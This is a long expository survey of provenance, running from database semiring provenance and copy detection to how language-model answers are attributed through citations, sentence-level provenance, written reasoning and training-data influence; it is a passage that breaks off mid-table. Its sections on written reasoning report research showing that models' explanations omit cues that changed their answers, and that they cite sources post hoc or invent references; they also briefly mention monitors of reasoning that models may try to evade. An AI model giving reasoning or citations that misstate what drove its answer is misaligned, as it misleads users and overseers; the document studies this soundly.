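Tagging general statements narrows the choice of semirings. For ordinary queries, one can compute a polynomial once and evaluate it later in any commutative semiring. Bourgaux and colleagues prove their version of this result for semirings in which *a* + *a* = *a*. When the conclusion is itself a general statement, they also need *a*·*a* = *a* and some further conditions. Their method does not cover the standard way of counting duplicates.

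A tag can also only mark a whole rule as right or wrong. In the zoologists' example, the query assumed that a cat that eats mice eats mice of every colour. With the tag *u* for this assumption, "cat, red" has the polynomial *p*·*s*·*u* and "cat, gray" has (*p*·*r* + *q*·*t*)·*u*. If the assumption fails only for red mice, setting *u* = 0 also removes "cat, gray", although nothing is wrong with it. Separate rules for each colour would solve this, but whoever wrote them would have to foresee where the general rule fails.

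Removing a bad rule also doesn't show what a correct one would have produced. To find out what the claimants with travel expenses should receive, the office has to write and run a new rule, which may need data that the old one never used, such as which payments were expenses. A language model has no separate list of rules to tag, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights learned in training.

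### Missing data

If a claimant is wrongly left off a list of awards, there is no output row and so no polynomial to examine. Research on why-not provenance tries to explain such absences. Meliou and colleagues reverse their definition of a cause, so that a missing row is a cause if adding it would produce the missing answer, perhaps after adding some other rows first. The method needs a list of rows that might be missing, supplied from elsewhere. If nobody thinks to list a report that an employer never sent, the method can't identify that report as the cause.

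Some answers also depend on a row being absent, as when DWP treats a claimant's earnings as nil because her employer has reported nothing. A query might list all registered claimants who have no earnings row. A late report would remove a claimant from this list, and deleting a false report would add one. Ordinary polynomials can't represent the addition, because setting symbols to 0 can remove outputs but never create them.

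The subtraction operation monus only partly solves the problem. Let *c* stand for a claimant's registration and *e* for her earnings row, so that the query computes *c* monus *e*. For polynomials, Sen and colleagues define monus as subtracting the coefficients of matching terms and stopping at zero. Since *c* and *e* are different terms, there is nothing to subtract, and the result is *c*, which leaves no record of the earnings row. Someone who later evaluates *c* with both rows present will wrongly conclude that the claimant belongs on the list. Recording the logical formula "*c* and not *e*" avoids this mistake and is enough for yes-or-no trust and for probabilities, but not for counting duplicates.

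Grädel and Tannen (2024) note in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* that earlier work on subtraction had not led to systematic tracking of absent information. They write *p* for a fact and *p̄* for its absence, and set *p*·*p̄* = 0 because no derivation can use both. The polynomial for the claimant's place on the list is then *c*·*ē*.

Their main example is a network of three points joined by arrows. We can think of it as a chess tournament between Ana, Ben and Cleo, with an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser. A player is dominant if they beat both of the others and lost to neither. Suppose the database records that Ana beat Cleo, Cleo beat Ben, and Ben beat Ana, so nobody is dominant. Let *p̄* be the absence of a win by Ana over Ben, and *t* the presence of Ben's win over Ana. The statement "Ana is not dominant" has the polynomial *p̄* + *t*,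 because either fact alone is enough to make it true. To make Ana dominant, someone would have to make both symbols 0 by adding a win for Ana over Ben and deleting his win over her.

The two kinds of symbol also complicate deletion. When someone deletes a fact, its absence becomes a new fact that may support other conclusions. Grädel and Tannen give a case in which setting the deleted facts' symbols to 0 reduces the polynomial for "nobody is dominant" to 0, even though the statement is still true. They solve this by starting with a more general polynomial that includes both symbols for every fact that might change, then setting the symbol that doesn't apply to 0.

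This approach can also suggest repairs. If the rules of the tournament guarantee a dominant player, the three results can't all be right. Among the changes that Grädel and Tannen allow, two repairs are minimal, and they amount to reversing either Ben's win over Ana or Cleo's win over Ben. Grädel and Tannen assign illustrative costs of 20 to an insertion, 15 to a deletion, and 5 or 10 to each fact already in place. Reversing Ben's win has a total cost of 45 and reversing Cleo's has a total of 50, so the lower-cost repair is to reverse Ben's. These costs have nothing to do with who won the games, so an organiser would have to ask the players or find the score sheets to learn that.

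The symbol *ē* has a similar limitation. It records that the database contains no earnings row for the claimant, which would also be true if she had worked for cash or her employer had missed the deadline.

### Copied sources

Two derivations of the same result can make it more trustworthy, depending on whether they could fail for the same reason. In the polynomial for "cat, gray", *p*·*r* + *q*·*t*, the feeding notes *p* and *q* each have a confidence score of 0.9, and the colour notes *r* and *t* have scores of 0.6 and 0.8. If these scores are probabilities, the mouse derivation (*p*·*r*) holds with probability 0.54 and the rat derivation (*q*·*t*) with probability 0.72.

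One zoologist wrote both *p* and *q*, however, and may have spent the whole week watching a ferret. In that case, both notes are wrong together. A colleague wrote both *r* and *t*, perhaps in bad light. The probability that at least one derivation holds depends on how far the notes share their errors:

| Assumption | Calculation | Probability of "cat, gray" |
|---|---|---|
| All four notes are independent | 1 − (1 − 0.54)·(1 − 0.72) | 0.871 |
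| *p* and *q* are right or wrong together | 0.9·(1 − 0.4·0.2) | 0.828 |
| In addition, *r* is right only if *t* is | 0.9·0.8 | 0.72 |

Under the last assumption, the mouse derivation adds nothing, because it holds only when the rat derivation also holds. The polynomial is the same in all three cases. Someone who knew about the ferret could replace *p* and *q* with a single symbol, but they would have to learn about it from outside the record.

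On the web, the usual reason for shared errors is copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, observe that research on provenance had dealt with records that users or applications already supply, whereas websites often copy without attribution. They therefore try to detect copying from the data alone. In their introductory example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers:

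| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
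| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source A gives the right employer for every researcher. Sources D and E copied from C, with a few slips, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Without D and E, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources each name a different employer. Source A has the best record on the other researchers, and giving it more weight produces the right answer for Carey.

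Shared mistakes are evidence of copying. A fact has only one true value but many possible false ones, so independent sources seldom make the same error. In a later test, Dong and colleagues used settings in which a source errs on 20% of items, each item has 100 possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of what it lists. These settings imply that two independent sources give the same false value for an item with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. The probability that both give the true value is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.768 if one copies, which is only 1.2 times as high.

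Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires detecting copying, so the algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two tasks until the answers settle. Dong and colleagues tested it on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. Majority voting gave the right authors for 71 books. Accounting for copying raised this to 83, and also accounting for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89. Popularity was a poor guide, since a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58.

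Falsifiers can fool the method. In simulations with 25 other sources, even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from a single source could not overturn one true value. But four were enough if that source was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of their values from it, because it then looked like an authority. Detecting copies also takes a lot of computation, and could make finding the truth ten to a hundred times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015). The method also needs rival sources to compare, and the payroll table has only one figure for each claimant.

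### The wrong question

The user who asked about Burton's films got a correct answer to a question about everyone with that surname. Every row was true, and the database ran the query correctly. In ordinary data work, it is hard to distinguish this kind of failure from false rows and bad rules. It is easier in computer-checked mathematics, which rules out most other errors.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows by fixed rules from axioms that mathematicians have agreed on or theorems it has already accepted. This is the strongest kind of derivation guarantee. No premise is an observation that somebody might have mistyped, and the guarantee holds whether a person or an AI system found the proof. However, the checker can't establish whether the formal statement of the theorem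 means what mathematicians intended.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusual release that consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper.

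To trust the result, people needed to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the whole proof, which was too long to read in a day. The Riemann hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. "Non-trivial" excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A formal version that included these would be false, so nobody could prove it. But if a slip in the definition excluded every zero that wasn't on the line, the theorem would be true by definition, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

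People therefore had to check the statement separately. Faisal's *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that, the day after the announcement, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared both the statement and the proof correct. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that the endorsement covered the classical hypothesis, while the code also proves a more general result.

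Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, most theorems are not famous enough to attract expert readers at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A computer can check the proofs, but checking that a statement matches its problem takes someone who knows the field, and checking a few hundred at once takes many such people.

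A formal theorem can also be narrower than the claims that accompany it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that every smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has its standard smooth structure. One exception is enough to disprove it. According to a build report cited in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one exception. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which Lean's check does not cover.

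Mathematicians could compare the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis with a settled statement of it, but a benefits office may have no such standard for its queries. "Did her employer report more than £2,000?" and "Did she earn more than £2,000?" have the same answer for most claimants, so testing the system on ordinary cases would not reveal which question its query encodes.

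## Do citations and explanations show what an answer was based on?

A language model has no query to inspect, so people who want to know where its answer came from usually rely on the citations and explanations that come with it.

Suppose the letter refusing the benefits claim reads "Your earnings last month were £9,000" and links to the payroll record. A reader could take three different claims from that link:

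| Claim | Test | Result for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the statement | Would a reader of the source agree that it backs the statement? | Yes, the record lists £9,000 |
| The source influenced the answer | Would the answer change if someone removed or altered the source? | Yes, if the system really used the record |
| The source is true | Does it match facts that someone has established independently? | No, she earned £900 |

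Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an answer, while contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced it. A source can do one without the other. If a model misreads a document, for instance, the document influences the answer without supporting it.

### Testing for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support through a test called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement *s* passes if the system supplies passages *P* along with it and an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

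One of their examples is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, even though the reader has to calculate his age. If a chatbot writes only "he was 25 years old", the evaluator must first use the conversation to work out who was 25 and when. Some cases are harder because they depend on background knowledge. A source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy and assumes that the figures are for the cinema versions.

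Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factual accuracy from AIS and leave the quality of the source to other measures. "According to the payroll record, she earned £9,000" passes if the record gives that figure, even if the figure is wrong.

Because human evaluation is slow, researchers often use a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe two common scores based on these judgements. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall is the share of statements with accurate citations. Trivial citations can distort these scores. For example, when asked how long the character Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*, one model cited three documents for the book's title and none for the answer, "three months".

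### Audits of citations

A citation can't show what an answer was based on if its source doesn't exist. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence* examined 162 references from an organisation's chat tool based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and could verify the existence of only 60. The prompt had not asked for references. Invented references have also reached journals. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is about one in 24,000 of the references checked, but the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

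Even when a cited source exists, it may not support the statement. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. They asked seven popular models 800 medical questions and collected 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements and nearly half of responses lacked full support.

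The figure for responses is higher because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If statements failed independently, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). So unless the responses were very short, the failures must have clustered in some of them.

The pipeline uses a language model as the judge. In the 2024 preprint of this work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The exact percentages therefore depend partly on the judge, although doctors' independent assessments also supported the 2025 results.

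The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service media, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit in which journalists judged responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the sample was 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages and 18 countries, and 45% had significant issues. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* adds that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mainly because of poor sourcing.

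The broadcasters have a stake in these findings. The EBU report calls for regulators to consider how prominently assistants show public-service content and for AI developers to answer for the quality of their products. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both audits, so the percentages may not describe current assistants.

A source that exists and supports the statement can still be a poor one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats a source's adequacy for the user's situation as a separate question, which depends on matters such as a study's date and the people it covered. Experts can judge such things consistently. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, they rated the reliability of 45 references from ChatGPT-4.0 and 268 from DeepSeek-V3, and a majority agreed on at least 97% of each set.

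Such ratings are only a stand-in for truth. A tax authority's payroll table would deserve a high rating for reliability despite the extra zero.

### Testing for influence

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. They contrast this with post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from its training and then picks a document that seems to match. Such a model might correctly name Berlin as the capital of Germany but cite a page about the city's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. If it happened to pick a page that names the capital, nobody could tell from the output whether it had used the page to produce the answer.

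To look for this behaviour, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations, on real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each phrase to another document, where it had no factual context. Then they asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

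Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment measures only how often a planted phrase leads to a citation. That rate may differ from how often ordinary citations point to documents the model didn't use. The researchers also acknowledge assuming that the planted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The result is good evidence that, for this model, matching words can be enough to trigger a citation.

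Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Their citations can help a reader check the answer but can't show what influenced it.

A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for the text that a model receives along with a question:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
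2. Delete a random selection of sentences and calculate the probability that the model would still generate the original statement. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting method favours formulas that give most sentences a weight of zero, because usually only a few matter.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

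In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. To check such scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the logarithm of the statement's probability falls. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. A larger drop means the scoring method has found more influential sentences.

Deleting several sentences at once matters when two of them state the same fact. Removing only one may change nothing, just as removing one of BayTours' boat trips left it in the boat query's result. Random selections leave out both sentences about a quarter of the time, so the scores reflect their shared effect.

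ContextCite can also find the sentence that a model misread, whereas a search for supporting sources might find nothing. Readers have reason to doubt a statement if the sentences that most influenced it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that showing a model these influential sentences greatly improved its ability to check its own statements. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some systems don't provide.

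### A witness for a language model's answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) adapt database provenance to language models. They work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A model can extract an officer's name from a 35-page file in seconds, but a journalist may have to read the whole file to check it.

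One shortcut is to ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin and colleagues tried this on 500 questions from each of five datasets, then asked each question again, giving the model only the sentences it had chosen. GPT-4o-mini gave its original answer again in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. These models are no longer current, but the test works on any model.

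The paper instead defines a verifiable provenance as a selection of sentences from a text, kept in their original order, that leads the model to give an answer equivalent to the one it gave to the same question using the full text. If the wording differs, a language model judges whether the two answers mean the same. Such judges were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 pairs of texts with known labels.

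A selection of sentences that reproduces the answer is the counterpart of a witness in database theory. The whole text always qualifies, so the useful selections are small. Lin and colleagues call a provenance minimal if deleting any single sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller selection of its sentences reproduces the answer.

For the database queries that why-provenance covers, these two conditions are equivalent, because adding rows never removes a result. But adding sentences can change a language model's answer. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the only selections that reproduce the answer are {1}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. Then {1, 2, 3} is minimal, because removing any one of its sentences changes the answer, even though sentence 1 alone is enough.

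Lin and colleagues define two kinds of monotonicity. A task is strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a provenance always gives another provenance. It is weakly monotonic if, for every provenance, there is at least one order in which the rest of the text can be added, one sentence at a time, without changing the answer. Across three models and three datasets, adding random sentences to a minimal provenance left the answer unchanged in 81% to 98% of cases. Between 96% and 100% of tasks passed the test for weak monotonicity.

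The paper states that every minimal provenance of a weakly monotonic task is strictly minimal, but this doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose the selections that work are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. Each can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time, through selections that also work. Yet {1, 2, 3} is minimal but not strictly minimal, because it contains {1}. The proof assumes a route from {1} to {1, 2, 3}, but the definition guarantees only a route from {1} to the full text. The conclusion holds for strongly monotonic tasks.

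### Prune, then refine

Testing every selection from *n* sentences would take about 2ⁿ runs. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text is feasible but slow. On research papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, shortens the search by working in two phases:

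1. **Prune.** BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It then adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking.
2. **Refine.** BLIP goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one that the answer doesn't need. If many sentences remain, it tries batches of one, two, four and so on, and returns to single sentences after a failure. It repeats the process until a complete pass deletes nothing.

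The result is always minimal because the last pass tries to delete each remaining sentence and fails. With the recommended settings, BLIP kept 3.3% of the text for research papers and 4.6% for Wikipedia pages. The search cost 1.3 times as much as the original answer for papers and 1.1 times as much for Wikipedia pages.

BLIP's selections always reproduce the answer, but only because BLIP never returns one that doesn't. Questions about tables provide a more independent check, since the correct source rows are known. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset and difficulty. When the models chose the rows themselves, they found exactly the correct ones for 58% to 83% of questions.

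Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to rate how useful the selected text was for judging answers about four documents. BLIP's selections averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by a search for relevant text. Some of BLIP's selections were too short for a human reader. One named an officer under "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force or only reported it.

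### Where reproducing the answer falls short

The average of the numbers 1 to 5 is 3, and the average of 3 alone is also 3, so {3} is a minimal provenance for the average even though all five numbers were used to calculate it. Lin and colleagues give this example and recommend the method mainly for questions that correspond to monotone queries. For a question such as which officers a file mentions at most three times, BLIP might return only one mention of each officer, so readers could not check the count.

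A selection can also reproduce an answer by coincidence. A model asked when a paper appeared might give the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper. BLIP can search for several minimal provenances, but a person has to decide which of them supports the answer.

BLIP shows that its sentences were enough for the model to reproduce the answer, but that doesn't prove they influenced the original answer. A model that learned Germany's capital in training may answer "Berlin" when given almost any sentence, or no sentence at all.

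Lin and colleagues call a provenance "true" if it would lead a human to the model's answer, and they say a wrong answer has no correct provenance. This definition works when a model misreads its text, because a journalist who sees the selected sentences can notice that they don't justify the answer. But someone who read the payroll record and the income limit in the refused claim would also have refused it, so the provenance would count as true.

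### Cited and influential documents

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) aims to measure correctness, citations and influence separately for the same answers. It uses 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires models to combine facts from several documents and lists the documents needed for each question. For each question, the system gave ten documents to Qwen2.5-3B, a small 3-billion-parameter model, and let it cite two. The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly and scored 71.55% for citation fidelity.

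Fidelity here means that the titles of the cited documents match those on the benchmark's list, not that the cited passages support the statement. The score for each question combines the share of citations that are on the list with the share of listed documents that the model cited. If the list has two documents and the model cites only one, it scores 2·(1·0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. Because a question can earn partial credit, the 18-point gap between the two results doesn't represent 18% of questions.

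Still, wrong answers often had good citations. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, those answers would account for only 53.53 of the 71.55 points. The wrong answers must therefore have averaged at least 39% for fidelity.

Faizan and Alharthi also describe a gap between the sources a model cites and those that influence it, but their evidence is a single worked case. Measuring influence would have taken about eleven runs per question, so they switched the measurement off for the full evaluation. In that case, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents on the benchmark's list. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each of the ten documents in turn, and classified seven uncited documents as influential and one of the two cited documents as not.

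These labels depend heavily on the scoring. A document's score is based on how much the answer's wording and set of citations change when the document is removed, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document produced very different wording. With that average across ten documents, the lowest score was at least about 0.65. The cited document counted as uninfluential only because the cut-off depended on the other documents' scores. Gaps like this may well be common, but this case is weak evidence that they are.

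### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps describe how the model supposedly combined its sources, so they are a claimed how-provenance, whereas a citation only points to a source. For the refused claim, the reasoning might be "Her earnings of £9,000 exceed the £2,000 limit, so she is ineligible", which corresponds to the polynomial *e*·*m*. Unlike a database, a model generates this account as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.

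Researchers can test whether a model's explanation matches what its answer was based on by adding a cue to the question. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, the cue influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

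In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a benefits office, a colleague's note in the file could change a model's decision in the same way, while the model's written reasoning mentioned only the claimant's income.

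Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that such hints provide only partial evidence, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out and so has no need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they look at tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing down the steps. The text is then part of the computation, so it is harder for the model to leave out what matters. Wallat and colleagues similarly note that models depend heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks but produce it after reaching the answer for others.

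On this view, written reasoning is least informative about easy decisions. Comparing £9,000 with £2,000 takes no intermediate steps, so the model could still decide even if the explanation in the refusal letter left out something that influenced the decision.

### Computational provenance

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, proposes to attach evidence of the computation to the output, so that a reader needn't rely on the model's own account. The experiment uses small models trained on an arithmetic task. The input is four numbers from 0 to 15, called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the model must pass through two internal states, *z*₂ and *z*₃, on the way to its answer *y*:

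- *z*₂ is the remainder when *a* + *b* + *c* is divided by 16.
- *z*₃ is the remainder when 5·*z*₂ + *d* is divided by 16.
- *y* is the remainder when *z*₃ is divided by 8.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Belay then reruns the model but replaces *z*₂ with 12. This changes *z*₃ to 13, but the answer is still 5. The two runs have the same input and answer but different internal paths. The change in *z*₃ also shows that the later computation uses *z*₂.

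During each run, trusted software records the states and adds a code, made with a secret key, that lets a verifier detect later changes to the record. The verified value of *z*₂ slightly shifts the choice between interchangeable words, such as "Here" or "Now", in a short report. A detector compares these choices over eight reports with the patterns for all 16 possible values. Belay tested two kinds of model on 128 pairs of runs, and then on another 128 set aside before training. The detector identified the right state in both runs of every pair.

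This works only if the recording software, the verifier and the secret key are trustworthy. Belay acknowledges that a separate authenticated record of the state would be simpler and stronger wherever someone can store one. Editing or paraphrasing the report might also remove the pattern, but the experiment did not test this.

A larger obstacle is that ordinary language models don't come with labelled states like *z*₂. Belay trained three more models on the same task without forcing them through the two states, and all three answered perfectly. In one of them, Belay used simple classifiers to look for *z*₂ at 20 places. The best classifier identified its value 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing, but this fell short of the standard set in advance. The model may represent *z*₂ in a form that these classifiers can't detect, or compute the answer in another way. Belay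 had no identified state to record, so it did not try to attach provenance to this model's output.

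## Can an output be traced to its training data, and does that help when the data are wrong?

A model that names Germany's capital without consulting a document learned the answer in training. Training data attribution is used to identify the training examples responsible for such an answer. This is a counterfactual question about how the output would change if developers trained the same model without a particular example.

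The direct way to test whether an output depends on a training example is to remove the example and train again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the gold standard, and database researchers do much the same when they delete a row and rerun a query. But training a large model can take months, compared with seconds for a query, and there may be billions of documents to test.

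The benefits office might face this problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it fine-tuned its model (trained an existing model further) on 10,000 past decisions, and in 200 of these, caseworkers wrongly counted reimbursed travel expenses as earnings. A claimant's payroll record is now accurate, but the model refuses her claim because it counts her reimbursed train fares as earnings. The documents it looked up don't explain the refusal, because the fault is in the decisions it learned from.

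### The influence function

Statisticians can estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set up the problem by giving each training example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is 1 normally and 0 if the example is absent. The function *f*(*w*) is some measurement of the model that results from training with those weights. Usually it is the loss on the output in question, a number that falls as the model finds that output more likely. The influence function is the rate at which *f* changes as each weight moves away from 1. Extending these rates in a straight line gives a prediction for any set of weights:

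*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ)·(*w*ᵢ − 1)

Removing example *i* changes its weight by −1, so the predicted change in the loss is −∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ.

For simple models, a formula gives these rates directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the score of a training document *d* for an output *q* as

τ(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

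The score estimates how much training on *d* reduced the loss on *q*. It has these parts:

- *L*(*q*) is the loss on the output, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. *L*(*d*) is the model's average loss per token on the document.
- ∇*L*(*q*), the gradient, lists how fast the output's loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. ∇*L*(*d*) is the same list for the document.
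- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives more weight to the flatter directions, in which one document can move the parameters a long way before the others pull them back.
- The symbol ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, after adjusting the second by *H*⁻¹, and adds up the results. The score is high if the changes that help the model predict the document also help it produce the output.

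A toy model with a single parameter θ shows how this works. It learns the average of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so θ = 4. Its loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², which has the gradient θ − *x*. The total training loss has a second derivative of 4, one for each number. Suppose the model makes a prediction in a case where the right answer is 2. The loss is ½·(4 − 2)² = 2, and the gradient is also 2. For the training number 10, the score is 2·¼·(4 − 10) = −3, and the minus sign means that training on the 10 made this prediction worse. The model is small enough to check every score by retraining:

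| Number removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The formula puts the numbers in the right order, but it predicts that removing the 10 would cut the loss by 3, from 2 to -1, which is impossible. Removing a quarter of the data is too large a change for a straight-line estimate to be accurate.

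Koh and Liang (2017) brought this method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and suggested using it to find mislabelled training examples. But neural networks don't meet its assumptions. Their loss has many low points instead of one, and developers often stop training before the model reaches any of them. The Hessian also has 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the EK-FAC approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an output's theme rather than its exact words.

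Such approximations produce plausible but not necessarily accurate lists of documents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

### Datamodels and the test against retraining

Another approach is to estimate each training example's influence by retraining many times. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained models on random subsets of the data, recorded how each one behaved on a given input, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its attribution score. ContextCite later applied the same idea to the sentences in a prompt, where it needs only a few dozen runs. Applying it to training data takes far more computation. The original work trained three million small image classifiers, according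 to *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025).

A linear formula cannot represent examples that stand in for each other. Suppose a model states a fact if its training set contains at least one of two documents, and each document appears in a random half of the subsets. The best linear formula is ¼ + ½·*x*₁ + ½·*x*₂, where *x* is 1 for a document that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

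| Documents present | Model states the fact | Linear prediction |
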